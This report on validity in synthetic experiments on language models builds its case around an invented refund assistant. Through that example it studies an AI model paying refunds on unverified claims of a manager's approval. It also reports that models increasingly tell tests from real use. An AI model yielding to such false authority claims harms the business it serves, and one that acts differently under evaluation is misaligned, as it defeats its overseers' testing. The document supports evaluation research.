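# Internal and ecological validity in controlled behavioural experiments on language models

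## The kinds of validity, and what a synthetic experiment is

A language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots and automated assistants are built on language models. Researchers who want to know how a model behaves can study records of its use, or they can run an experiment in which they give the model a set of written situations, change one thing between them, and compare what it does. In the strictest experiments, a computer program writes the situations and the researcher chooses every detail. With that much control, researchers can fairly easily tell what caused a change in behaviour, but it is much harder to tell whether the model would do the same with actual customers, whose messages no researcher wrote.

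Psychologists argued over this difficulty for most of the twentieth century, and people who experiment on language models now use their terms. Some of these terms are ambiguous, especially "ecological validity".

### The behavioural policy

In an invented example, an online shop uses a language model to handle refunds. The model can look up orders and pay money back. A customer asks for a refund that the shop's rules do not allow and claims, without proof, that a manager has approved an exception. The model can pay, refuse, ask for evidence or pass the case to a human employee.

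Given the same message twice, the assistant may act differently, because models usually pick their words partly at random. A description of its behaviour therefore needs probabilities. Write *x* for the features of the situation and *a* for an action. The behavioural policy, π(*a* | *x*), is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *x*. With made-up figures, it might look like this:

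| Action | Customer mentions no approval | Customer says a manager approved |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the refund | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Refuses | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Asks for proof | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Passes the case on | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Each column sums to 1. The claim raises the rate of paying from 0.05 to 0.30, an increase of 25 percentage points. Interpreting the table doesn't require assuming that the model has motives or understands what a manager is.

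When the model has to choose from a fixed list of answers, a researcher can compute these probabilities directly. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) divides the model's probability for each permitted answer by *Z*, the total probability of all the permitted answers. If *Z* is 0.1, nine tenths of what the model would write falls outside the list, and the resulting percentages describe only the remaining tenth. The recommended practice is to reword the prompt until *Z* is close to 1 before running the experiment. A researcher can't do this calculation for an assistant that writes freely and operates a payment system, and instead starts many new conversations and counts the outcomes.

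There is a catch in the notation. The features *x* never settle the exact wording, and the wording matters to the model. Strictly, then, the policy is an average:

π(*a* | *x*) = Σₜ P(*t* | *x*) · p(*a* | *t*)

Here *t* is one complete text, p(*a* | *t*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* given exactly that text, and P(*t* | *x*) is how often a situation with features *x* is worded that way. The weights P(*t* | *x*) differ between texts generated by a researcher's program and texts written by real customers. Two teams can therefore measure the same model's policy towards customers who claim a manager's approval and get different numbers, even if both calculate correctly.

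### What "fully synthetic" means

In a fully synthetic experiment, a program called the generator builds every text, and no sentence comes from real use. The researcher writes templates, which are fixed texts with slots, and lists of values for the generator to put in the slots. The features the researcher sets, such as who the customer says approved the refund, are called factors, and one combination of their values is a cell. Because the generator places every detail, the researcher knows what each text contains without reading it and can produce two texts that differ in a single clause.

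The prose in synthetic materials tends to be unnatural. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) gives examples from data sets used to train and test systems that take instructions in ordinary language. One set of instructions for a simulated robot has a vocabulary of a few dozen words. In a restaurant-booking dialogue, the customer changes the size of the party, then moves the dinner from Rome to Bombay, then changes the cuisine and the price range, mostly using the same stock sentence. De Vries and colleagues explain that the designers of such dialogues write the template for each turn separately, so the turns don't form a coherent conversation. None of these data sets was used in a causal experiment, but a refund generator can fail in the same way, producing an unrealistic customer even when every field is correct.

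The researcher can also give another language model a brief ("a complaint from a customer who says a manager approved the refund") and use whatever text it returns. These texts are more varied and usually read better, but the researcher no longer knows everything that is in them. If the writing model makes customers who claim a manager's approval a little more polite than the others, politeness will vary along with the factor being tested.

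To make an edited real document, the researcher changes one detail in an actual transcript. This is attractive because it keeps the original typing errors and digressions. But the researcher did not choose the rest of the transcript, so an inserted claim of approval may contradict something the customer says later.

Market researchers and some social scientists also use "synthetic" in a related sense, which causes confusion. They call language models that answer surveys in place of people "synthetic respondents". In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) borrow a list of roles that separates these stand-ins from models as experimental subjects, which researchers study for their own sake. In the refund example the model is the subject, and only its surroundings are synthetic. Much of the methodological writing comes from work on stand-ins, but much of it also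 applies to experiments on models as subjects.

### Four kinds of validity

*Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) sets out the standard scheme and defines validity as the approximate truth of an inference. It opens with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that Hans was responding to signals that people around him gave unintentionally. Hans did tap out the answers, but it was wrong to infer that he was doing arithmetic. Calling an experiment valid is therefore imprecise, because the same experiment can support a sound conclusion about cause and a poor one about generality. A design choice that strengthens the conclusion about cause sometimes weakens the one about generality.

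Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the treatment and the outcome are related, and how strongly. A researcher runs each version of the refund chat ten times, sees six refunds with the claim of a manager's approval and four without it, and reports that the claim works. But if the true rate were 50% in both versions, two batches of ten would still differ by two or more about half the time. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, adds a threat specific to models. Replies from one continuing conversation influence each other, so ten of them are not ten separate observations.

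Internal validity concerns whether the factor the researcher varied caused the observed difference, here whether the customer's claim of approval made refunds more frequent. If the researcher included an order number only in the version that mentions the manager, the order number might account for the whole increase. Some causes of this kind don't appear in the text. Lin lists changes to the model itself and the settings that control randomness. If a company updates its model between Monday's batch and Tuesday's, the update can create a difference that looks like an effect of the claim.

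Experimenters on language models have one large advantage over experimenters on people. A fresh conversation carries no memory of the last one (provided that any memory feature is off), so the same model can answer both versions of a text. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), an example of close control, tested ten models on material from twelve studies of human subjects and described the participant to the model in four ways: no description, a role, a role with demographic details, and all of that with a life story. Task instructions and stimuli stayed identical, so a reliable difference between the four has to come from the description. It is less clear whether the difference comes from the identity described or just from the amount of text, since each description adds to the one before.

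The term "internal validity" also has looser uses. Bit by Bit's *Validity*, a section of an online textbook on social research, ties it to whether researchers carried out the procedures correctly. Chidichimo and colleagues use it for how a model's answers behave when someone repeats a question, rephrases it or alters the survey around it, and they acknowledge in a footnote that others reserve the term for causal identification. Stable answers do not establish causal identification. An assistant could answer each version of the refund chat the same way every time, and the difference between its answers to different versions could still be due to the order number rather than the manager. Below, "internal validity" always has the causal sense, meaning how far a difference seen in a study can be credited to the factor that the researcher changed.

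Construct validity concerns the inference from the particulars of a study to the general concepts they stand for. Suppose the refund researcher has removed the stray order number, has plenty of data, and concludes that the assistant defers to authority. The customer's sentence mentions an authority, but it also tells the assistant that an exception exists. The assistant might pay just as often if the customer wrote that the shop's website had announced the exception. In that case the sentence did cause the refunds, but the researcher has misnamed the effect. Lin thinks this risk is especially high with concepts from psychology, because tests designed for people assume mechanisms that a model may lack. For example, the probability a model assigns to a word may not mean the same thing as a person's reported confidence.

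External validity is how far a causal result holds elsewhere. The concept originally covered persons and settings, and Shadish and colleagues extended it to variants of the treatment and of the outcome measure. In this report, models take the place of persons. The refund effect lacks external validity if it disappears when the shop moves to a newer model, or when the customer attributes the exception to "your colleague on the phone" instead of a manager.

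Such failures are often partial. Bit by Bit describes an experiment in 300 Californian homes, where people used less electricity after learning how their consumption compared with their neighbours'. Later researchers tested reports making the same comparison in 111 further experiments across the country, with about 8.5 million households. Consumption fell again, but it fell less at sites that joined later, perhaps because the first utilities to sign up had the most environmentally minded customers.

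### Two meanings of ecological validity

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s for the correlation between a cue that an organism can perceive and a property of the world that it cannot perceive directly. At the refund desk, a customer's claim that a manager approved the refund is such a cue. In 1,000 of the invented shop's chats, 100 customers make this claim, and it is true for 80 of them. Of the 900 who don't make it, 20 also had approval. The correlation between claiming approval and having it is therefore about 0.78, which is the cue's ecological validity in Brunswik's sense. This correlation describes the shop's customers and doesn't depend on whether the shop has an assistant or anyone has run an experiment.

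Brunswik had a separate name, representative design, for his advice to experimenters. Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, explains that psychologists took care to sample their participants but then generalised freely over situations they had never sampled, which Brunswik called a double standard. Hammond's example is studies of how well people judge character, in which a researcher would recruit fifty to several hundred judges and often give them only one person to judge. An experimenter who tests ten models on one refund dispute makes the same mistake. Brunswik's remedy was to specify the conditions the result should apply to and then sample situations from them, including their uncertainty. Mazes at the time usually rewarded one path every time and the other never, but in a study published in 1939 he ran rats through a maze with uncertain rewards, reasoning that natural cues are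 seldom perfectly reliable.

Most people now use "ecological validity" to mean whether a result holds in natural settings. Hammond objected strongly to this newer usage. He argued that it robbed a precise term of its meaning and confused it with representative design, which was what people who asked for more ecological validity actually wanted. He also objected that they justified their claims by likeness to the "real world", a concept he considered absurd because nobody had specified its properties. Even Shadish and colleagues, in a footnote meant to clear up the confusion, give the original meaning as a method of sampling settings and participants, which by Hammond's account is representative design.

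Hammond was not sure who had started it. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, names Martin Orne and defends both uses, arguing that the ecological validity of an experiment's cues determines that of the experiment. The refund figures show how this can happen. If the generator tosses one coin to decide whether the customer claims approval and another to decide whether she has it, the correlation between the two drops from 0.78 to zero, and false claims rise from 2% of chats at the shop to 25% in the experiment. An assistant that cannot check, and pays 30% of the people who claim approval, pays out on a false claim in 0.6% of chats at the shop and 7.5% in the experiment, with the same policy in both. Kihlstrom's connection therefore seems worth keeping, although an experiment can differ from real use in ways other than broken correlations between cues.

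*The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020), a later critique, is less about the history of the word than about how people use it. It objects that researchers call experiments artificial or too simple but rarely say by what standard. It cites a dispute from the end of the nineteenth century, when Wesley Mills dismissed Edward Thorndike's experiments on cats in puzzle boxes as unnatural, and Thorndike replied that Mills had named no concrete fault in the boxes. It recommends that researchers name the specific context instead of referring to "the real world". If people hardly look at each other while baking a cake together, researchers should report that as a finding about attention during cake-baking.

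This advice is sound, and researchers can follow it without giving up the term "ecological validity". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defends the term's change in meaning by arguing that ideas evolve, but complains that researchers use it as a formality or to attack each other's work. Research on language systems adopted the current sense some time ago. De Vries and colleagues treat ecological validity as a special case of external validity, concerned with whether findings hold in naturally occurring situations. One of their examples is a collection of more than 750,000 questions about photographs. The task was partly motivated by helping blind people, but the questions came from sighted people who had been told to stump a smart robot.

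From here on, we use "ecological validity" in its current sense, meaning how far a result holds in the setting where the behaviour naturally occurs. For a language model, that setting is real use. We should specify the setting each time, as Holleman and colleagues recommend. For the refund assistant, it is the chats in which this shop's customers ask for refunds that its rules do not allow.

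## Decide which claim the experiment must support

A shop owner about to deploy the refund assistant might want to know whether it will ever pay someone without proof of approval, whether mentioning a manager makes payment more likely, or how often the shop will lose money this way. Researchers can easily run an experiment that answers one of these questions and report it as an answer to another, so they should write down the claim before building any scenarios. A scenario generator can supply everything needed to support some claims, but very little of what is needed for others.

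### Occurrence, effect and rate

An occurrence claim is that a behaviour can happen, for example that the assistant can pay a refund because a customer says, without proof, that it was approved. One verified case is enough to support it, even if the researcher invented the customer, because the claim is only that some text leads this model to pay. Construct validity still matters, because the case has to be a real instance of the behaviour. If the generator mistakenly put a note of approval in the order record, the assistant had proof, and the case doesn't support the claim.

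Finding no case is much weaker evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, points out that a model which produces a harmful output only rarely will usually pass a test, just as a model incapable of it would. A clean record does bear on how common the behaviour is. Kaur compares a harm rate *p*₁ with a lower rate *p*₀ and asks how much less probable *n* clean trials are under the higher one:

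Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

If the assistant never pays in 520 independent generated chats, that result is about 0.07 times as probable at a payment rate of 1% as at 0.5%, which is good evidence for the lower rate. It is about 0.77 times as probable at 0.1% as at 0.05%, which is hardly evidence at all. The researcher can therefore argue against a rate of 1% in chats of that kind, but not against a rate of 0.1%.

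An effect claim is a claim that a factor changes how often the behaviour happens. To claim that mentioning a manager makes payment more likely, the researcher needs statistical conclusion validity and internal validity, and generated chats are better for both than the shop's own records. Most of the shop's customers who claim approval really have it, so comparing them with other customers would mix the effect of their words with the effect of anything that comes with a real approval, such as a note on the order. With generated chats, the researcher can produce each chat both with and without the mention of a manager. Calling the result "deference to authority" also requires construct validity, and expecting the same result from next year's model requires external validity.

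A rate claim says how often the behaviour happens in real use. It needs ecological validity. It doesn't need internal validity, because a researcher can count payments without knowing what caused them. In the notation of the behavioural policy:

rate of *a* in real use = Σₓ P(*x*) · π(*a* | *x*)

Here P(*x*) is the share of real chats with features *x*. Researchers can get it from the shop's records but not from generated chats, because they decided how many of each kind to write. The earlier estimate that the assistant pays out on a false claim in 0.6% of the shop's chats used those records, but also assumed that the assistant pays 30% of false claims. If that 30% came from generated wording, and the assistant paid only 10% of real customers who made false claims in their own words, the rate would be 0.2% of chats.

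According to an essay on the Brunswik Society's website (2022), representative design rests on the rule that researchers may generalise only to circumstances they have sampled. A generator samples from the researcher's own lists, so by this rule its results generalise only to the circumstances those lists cover. Kaur likewise objects to treating a harm rate as a property of the model, because the rate also depends on how the testers try to provoke the harm, score the replies and choose the cases.

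Researchers often have evidence that something happens long before they have evidence of how frequently it happens. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery as well documented, but says there is still limited systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are.

### Mook's defence of artificial experiments

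*In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983), by the psychologist Douglas Mook, replied to critics who dismissed laboratory studies because the participants or the setting were unrepresentative. Mook argued that many of these studies were never meant to predict what happens outside the laboratory. Some show what can happen, even if it rarely does. Others test whether a theory's predictions hold in the laboratory. When researchers do generalise, the artificial setting can strengthen their case, for instance if an effect appears under conditions that should have suppressed it.

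Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, worried that Mook had conceded too much, because an artificial observation may be exactly what a test of a theory needs. In Chow's example, one person thinks a road is wet because it rained, and another thinks someone washed it. Wet streets in a nearby town would fit either explanation about equally well. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree would favour rain, although leaves resemble a road much less than streets do.

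The refund effect also has two rival explanations, the manager's rank and the news that an exception exists. Collecting more realistic chats won't separate them if customers who mention a manager nearly always mention an exception too. The researcher needs chats that real customers would hardly ever write, such as one where a warehouse trainee announces the exception and one where a manager sympathises but says there is no exception. If the assistant gives refunds as often on the trainee's word as on the manager's, that is evidence against the rank explanation, however rarely trainees announce exceptions in real life.

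The measured action also has to distinguish between the explanations. Chow argues that the action in Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study did not. Participants pressed a key to punish a "learner" for mistakes, but they may have done so because they thought they were helping him learn. Paying a refund is ambiguous in the same way, since it both helps the customer and complies with the supposed manager.

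Mook's defence therefore applies to many synthetic experiments on language models, including most tests of why a model does something. It also applies to simple refutations. If the company that sells the assistant says the assistant cannot make a payment without an approval on file, a single payment without one disproves the claim, even if the chat that produced it was absurd.

The defence does not help someone who wants to estimate a rate. Chow describes an "agricultural model" of experiments, in which researchers spread a fertiliser on test plots to learn what it will do on farms. They are right to worry about whether the soil and seeds are typical. The shop owner is in the same position, and so is anyone who tests a model to decide whether to release it.

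Mook's argument also fails when there is no theory. In his account, a theory predicts what should happen in the laboratory, and the result counts for or against the theory. A researcher who has merely noticed that a certain phrase raises payments has no basis for generalising the finding beyond the prompts that produced it. Chow goes further and says that ecological validity is a property of theories, so an experiment's artificiality is irrelevant to it. This seems too strong for language models, because their behaviour depends on exact wording. A theory tested only on one generator's sentences may be true only of those sentences.

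Showing that a behaviour can occur is less interesting for a language model than for a person, because a model will write almost anything if prompted to. For example, an assistant instructed to pay everybody will do so. Kaur similarly points out that a safety test can't distinguish safe models from unsafe ones if it draws harmful output from both equally often. A claim that a behaviour can occur should therefore state the conditions, and they shouldn't be ones under which any model would behave that way.

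Artificiality strengthens a generalisation only if it makes the effect less likely. If the assistant pays even though its instructions say that managers never approve exceptions, we can reasonably expect it to pay under laxer instructions. But a generated chat may read like an exercise with no money at stake, which might make payment more likely. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so researchers should not assume that an artificial setting makes failure less likely.

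### Does control cost realism?

Many experimenters believe they must give up external validity to get internal validity. Donald Campbell, who introduced the two terms, wrote with Julian Stanley in 1963 that the two were "frequently at odds", and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright has called the trade-off a "well-known methodological truism". *Why a Trade-Off?* (Jiménez-Buedo and Miller, 2010) examines the reasoning behind it. To credit a difference to one factor, a researcher keeps the other factors constant, which makes the setting artificial. Outside that setting, the other factors vary and interact with the one under study, so the result is less likely to hold.

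The premise about constancy is true only in a narrower sense than the argument needs, because other factors must be the same in the two versions of a chat but can differ from one pair of chats to the next. Critics call some economic games artificial because players never learn who their partners are. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller argue that if acquaintance matters, the problem is that these games fix it at one level, and that an experimenter could instead match players by how well they know each other or randomise across levels of acquaintance.

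The same is true of refunds. Suppose the claim of approval raises the payment rate by 25 percentage points in short, polite chats and by 5 points in long, angry ones, and 80% of the shop's chats are long and angry. A researcher who generates only short, polite chats will report 25 points, while the average over the shop's mix is 0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 points. The researcher can get both numbers by generating pairs of both kinds. This preserves internal validity, because each pair still differs only in the claim.

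"Artificial" is also too vague to support the argument. It can mean that people behave differently when they know someone is studying them, which Jiménez-Buedo and Miller say would weaken the causal conclusion as well as its generality. It can also mean that the measure is a poor stand-in for the concept, as when an experimenter measures trust by counting the tokens players share. This is a failure of construct validity and does little to improve internal validity. In a co-authored 2021 article, Jiménez-Buedo argues that researchers oversimplify what experiments can show when they divide validity into internal and external and forget construct validity.

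A natural setting also doesn't always mean less control over the cause. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller's main example is an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini at ten day-care centres in Haifa. Six of the centres began to fine parents who arrived ten or more minutes late. More parents then came late, and they continued to do so after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini proposed that parents had previously been unsure what would happen if they were late, and that the fine set a price on lateness. A laboratory could not easily reproduce that uncertainty, so they needed the natural setting to study the cause they were interested in. Repeating the experiment in other places would both test their explanation and show how widely it holds.

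Another common view is that a study needs internal validity before it can have external validity. If the order number caused the extra refunds, there is no effect of the manager to look for at the shop. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller find this view in several writers and argue that it fits badly with the idea of a trade-off between the two. If a study with no internal validity has no external validity either, nobody can gain external validity by giving up internal validity, and an uncontrolled study has no external validity to give up in return for control.

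This objection is strong against an all-or-nothing version of the trade-off and weaker if validity comes in degrees. In the shop example, the true average effect is 9 points. A researcher who inserts the claim into real transcripts gets an estimate of 12, because some insertions clash with the rest of the chat. The flawless synthetic study of short, polite chats gives 25. The transcript study has less internal validity, but its estimate is closer to the true effect. An experiment needs some internal validity, but maximising it isn't always worth the loss of ecological validity.

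Jiménez-Buedo and Miller also say that most experimenters look for causal tendencies rather than exact predictions, and assume that these tendencies hold across many conditions. An anonymous referee, in a reply they include in a footnote, said that an empiricist can't be satisfied with assuming this. On that view, researchers have to repeat the experiment under different conditions to learn whether they have found a tendency at all.

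The most convincing reply is that resources are limited. Shadish and colleagues defend the trade-off partly for this reason, and partly because organisations willing to allow random assignment may be untypical. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller dismiss this defence as merely practical, but a researcher still has to work within a budget. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes such a trade-off in research on training. Hardly anyone can afford to train the largest models repeatedly, so researchers run controlled experiments on small ones, which can't show on their own whether the results hold for large ones. Researchers also use cheaper substitutes for the treatment. To study how much private data a model leaks, they often train a finished model on the data several times, although the original training would have used the data once. König and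 colleagues conclude that this tends to overestimate the leakage.

If control regularly reduced generality, laboratory and field results should disagree. Craig Anderson and colleagues compared the two on 38 topics in 1999 and found a lot of agreement, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*. But topics with enough studies to compare may be the ones where laboratory work had already gone well. Mitchell (2012) also sees the trade-off most directly in laboratory studies of how people handle complex social situations, which a disputed refund resembles. Control does not seem to destroy realism as a rule, but researchers who can run only a few variations will often have to choose between the two.

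### Running the same text again

Language models make this choice much easier when an experiment can reuse a saved conversation. A long, realistic situation is hard to repeat exactly with human participants. But a model starts each conversation afresh, so a researcher can save a chat of forty messages, with the order history, the shop's rules and the customer's digressions, and send it to the same model hundreds of times, adding a clause about the manager in half the runs. The rest of the text is identical in every run, so the chat's length and untidiness do not reduce internal validity.

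If *t* is the saved text and *t*′ is the same text with the clause added, the clause's effect on this chat is p(pay | *t*′) − p(pay | *t*). Averaging over many saved chats gives the effect for that collection. If the researcher drew the chats at random from the shop's records, the average applies to the shop. The clause must not contradict the rest of the chat, and the model version and settings must stay the same.

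This method measures only the model's next reply. In an interactive simulation, a second model plays the customer and a program imitates the payment system, so the transcript grows as the assistant acts. The clause changes the assistant's first reply, the simulated customer responds to that reply, and a few turns later the two chats may have little in common. With four possible actions at each turn, three turns allow 64 sequences.

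If the researcher added the clause to randomly chosen conversations and changed nothing else, any reliable difference in final payments is still an effect of the clause, but on the whole simulation rather than on the assistant alone. For example, the assistant may ask for proof more often after a claim of approval, and the simulated customer may then invent a reference number. Using a different model to play the customer could change the result even if the assistant stayed the same.

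Scripting the customer's replies keeps the text more stable, but the customer may answer questions that the assistant never asked. Alternatively, the researcher can stop a simulation just before the decision, save the transcript, and rerun only the next reply with and without the clause. This measures the clause's effect on one decision in a realistic chat, but not how the clause would have changed the conversation leading up to it.

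### What each design allows a researcher to write

The results in this table are invented.

| Claim | Design | Permitted wording |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour can occur | A generated chat that produces the behaviour again when the researcher reruns it | "The assistant paid without proof in 3 of 200 runs of this chat." |
| The behaviour is uncommon in generated chats | Many independent generated chats with no case | "The assistant never paid in 520 generated chats, so a rate of 1% in such chats is unlikely." |
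| A factor changes the behaviour in generated chats | Pairs of generated chats that differ only in the factor | "In these chats, a claim of approval raised payments from 5% to 30%." |
| The factor works for a particular reason | Generated chats that separate the rival explanations, however unnatural | "Payments rose with the speaker's rank when the announced exception stayed the same." |
| The factor changes the next reply in real chats | A random sample of real chats, rerun with and without the factor | "In a random sample of the shop's September chats, adding the claim raised payments in the next reply by 9 points." |
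| A factor changes the outcome of a simulated conversation | Interactive simulations, with the factor assigned at random | "With this simulated customer, the claim raised final payments by 15 points." |
| The behaviour occurs at a given rate in real use | A count in a random sample of real chats; generated chats alone are not enough | "The assistant paid on a false claim in about 0.6% of the shop's September chats." |

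## Build the scenarios and rule out other explanations

Suppose the refund researcher wants evidence that mentioning a manager's approval makes the assistant pay more often in generated chats, and that the manager's rank is the reason. The researcher should first write down the suspected policy as a claim that could turn out to be false. For example, the claim could be that the assistant pays more often when the person who supposedly approved the refund has a higher rank, other things being equal.

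### Rival policies

The next step is to list other policies that would give the same answers. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Psychology*, recommend borrowing this habit from experimental psychology, where much of the work goes into controls that leave a behaviour with only one explanation. An assistant that pays 5% of customers who claim no approval and 30% of those who mention a manager might be doing any of the following:

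- giving weight to the manager's rank
- accepting any report that somebody at the shop made an exception
- paying small sums readily, if customers who mention a manager happen to ask for less
- paying customers who show a receipt, if those who mention a manager happen to have one
- reacting to the word "manager", whatever the manager is supposed to have said

The researcher then chooses factors that would lead these policies to different decisions. Claimed approval has three values: none, a colleague (an employee with no special authority) and a manager. Like the warehouse trainee earlier, the colleague separates the effect of the manager's rank from the effect of being told about an exception. The other factors are the amount (small, medium or large) and whether the customer shows a receipt, which proves the purchase but not the approval. The generator produces every combination of these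 values, giving 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 cells, so customers who mention a manager ask for the same amounts and have receipts just as often as customers who don't.

These cells can't rule out a reaction to the word "manager", so the researcher also needs the version mentioned earlier, in which the manager says there is no exception. If payments rise there too, the approval isn't what raises them. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) uses this kind of control on moral choices, adding a short cue that favours one option and then one that favours the other. On three sets of dilemmas, the cues moved choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, compared with 1 to 2.5 points when the test was repeated with no cue.

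Every new yes-or-no factor doubles the number of cells. A factor belongs in the design if it would change the model's behaviour under one of the rival policies.

### Templates, slots and the scored action

A template for this study is a short order record followed by a customer's message. Some slots hold the three factors, and the generator fills the rest at random with details that shouldn't matter, such as the product, the order number and the reason for the return. The random details still have to fit the factors. Headphones can plausibly cost £15, £90 or £450, so the price can change while the product stays the same. If every large refund were for a laptop, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the amount from the effect of the product.

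```
approval = [none, colleague, manager]
amount   = [£15, £90, £450]
receipt  = [no, yes]

for each base case:
    pick a template at random
    pick product, reason, order number and delivery date at random
    for each combination of approval, amount and receipt:   # 18
        fill the template and save the text with its labels

shuffle all the saved texts
for each text:
    start a new conversation
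    list the four permitted actions in random order
    run the assistant and save everything it does
    paid = 1 if the payment log shows a refund on this order, else 0
```

Here are two of the 18 versions of one base case. In the first, the customer claims no approval:

> Order 58213. Headphones, £90. Delivered 64 days ago. Returns accepted for 30 days. Receipt attached: yes.
>
> Hello, I'd like to return the headphones I bought from you. They work fine, but I never use them. I rang the shop on Tuesday and somebody there confirmed my order number. Could you refund my card?

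In the second, the customer claims a manager's approval:

> Order 58213. Headphones, £90. Delivered 64 days ago. Returns accepted for 30 days. Receipt attached: yes.
>
> Hello, I'd like to return the headphones I bought from you. They work fine, but I never use them. I rang the shop on Tuesday and a manager approved this as an exception. Could you refund my card?

The sentence about the order number is a placebo. Without it, the customer who doesn't claim approval would write a shorter message and mention no phone call, and either difference might affect the assistant.

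Researchers usually keep their texts in a table with one row per text. *MacBehaviour* (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024) describes such a table for a study of whether models infer a person's gender from the sound of an invented name. One conversation contains the fragment "Although Pelcra was sick" and another "Although Pelcrad was sick". Every sentence appears with both kinds of name, so the sentence can't explain a difference in the model's responses to the two kinds.

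The researcher also has to define what counts as paying before seeing any results. In this design, paying means that a refund on the order appears in the payment log by the end of the assistant's first turn. A partial refund counts, but store credit or a promise to pay later does not. These decisions are somewhat arbitrary, but a researcher who makes them after reading the replies can easily choose the ones that favour the hypothesis.

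### The effect and what randomisation guarantees

Let *Y* be 1 if the assistant pays and 0 if it doesn't, and let *x* now stand for one combination of amount and receipt. *Y*(1, *x*) is the outcome when the customer claims a manager's approval, and *Y*(0, *x*) is the outcome when the customer claims none. The effect of the claim at *x* is

τ(*x*) = E[*Y*(1, *x*) − *Y*(0, *x*)]

where E means the average over templates, random details and the model's own randomness. There are six combinations of amount and receipt, so the average effect over the design is

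τ̄ = (1/6) Σₓ τ(*x*)

With invented results, the whole experiment might look like this:

| Amount | Receipt | No approval claimed | Colleague | Manager | τ(*x*), manager against none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £15 | No | 6% | 26% | 42% | 36 points |
| £15 | Yes | 12% | 36% | 56% | 44 points |
| £90 | No | 3% | 16% | 28% | 25 points |
| £90 | Yes | 6% | 21% | 36% | 30 points |
| £450 | No | 1% | 3% | 6% | 5 points |
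| £450 | Yes | 2% | 6% | 12% | 10 points |
| Average | | 5% | 18% | 30% | 25 points |

Both explanations are partly right. A colleague's approval raises payments by 13 points, and a manager's approval adds another 12. The claim's effect also varies a lot around the average, and is small for a £450 refund. The average gives each combination equal weight, although the shop's customers would not present them all equally often.

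In an experiment on people, researchers can't observe both *Y*(1, *x*) and *Y*(0, *x*) for the same person at the same moment, so they assign people to the two versions at random. The groups then differ only by chance, and the difference between their averages is an unbiased estimate of the effect. A model can answer both versions, so the other details are identical and not just similar on average. A researcher who wants more variety for the same money could instead assign each base case to one randomly chosen cell and rely on randomisation to balance the other details.

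The matched design still needs some randomness. Details should be chosen at random so that the researcher can't pick ones that suit the hypothesis, and the texts should be run in shuffled order so that a model update can't fall between all the runs of one version and all the runs of the other.

The guarantee covers the inserted text as a whole, so the researcher can't use it to work out which property of the sentence mattered. It also doesn't protect against mistakes made after the assistant has replied. Most of the problems below come from one of these two gaps.

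### Order, labels and wording

Models can favour an option because of its position or its label. Hagendorff and colleagues list several such biases, including a tendency to rely on whatever comes last in a prompt and a preference for words common in the training data. If the instructions always list "pay" last, the assistant may pay more often in every cell. This bias mostly cancels out when the researcher compares two versions, but it can hide an effect, because an assistant that already pays 98% of customers can't pay many more. To prevent this, the researcher should shuffle the actions in every run, record each order, and check whether the payment rate depends on it.

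Wording is harder to deal with. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword 1,500 problems from three standard tests, about 20 times each, in ways that should leave the right answer unchanged. They then tested eight openly available models of modest size on these versions. A model's best-case score is the share of problems for which it answered at least one version correctly, and its worst-case score is the share for which it answered every version correctly. The two scores differed by 74.7 points on average. On a school mathematics test, Phi-4 scored 93.4% with the original wording, 99.2% in the best case and 38.2% in the worst.

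The worst case is a very severe standard, because a model with an independent 95% chance of answering each of 20 versions correctly would get all 20 right only 36% of the time. Thakur and colleagues also relied on a second language model, with no human check, to confirm that the rewordings didn't change the answer. When Phi-4 failed one rewording, it replied that it didn't have enough information, which would be correct if the rewording had lost a number. The results for each type of rewording are easier to interpret. Adding blank space made the models fail 11.7% of the problems they had previously got right, and breaking the problem into a series of smaller questions made them fail 48.9%.

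A template that raises or lowers all payments equally does not distort the refund researcher's comparison, because both versions of a base case use the same template. A template whose wording changes the size of the effect is a more serious problem. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found that wording often does this. They asked models to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble, with the outcomes framed either as gains ("200 people are saved") or as losses. They then measured how much more often each model chose the sure outcome under the gain framing. When the models had no further information, the size of this effect varied across three wordings of the same scenarios, by as little as 7 percentage points in one model and as much as 50 in another. With 60 runs per wording under each framing, noise could explain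 a difference of 7 points but not one of 50.

The figures can be just as unstable for models that act on their own. *Read and Ignore* (2026) gave models tasks in simulated public services. In one scenario, a Qwen model stated in 60% of runs under the original prompt that it needed an instruction. It did so in no runs under one rewording and in every run under another. Each wording had only ten runs, but chance alone is unlikely to have produced both extremes. Each model's broad type of outcome stayed the same across the wordings.

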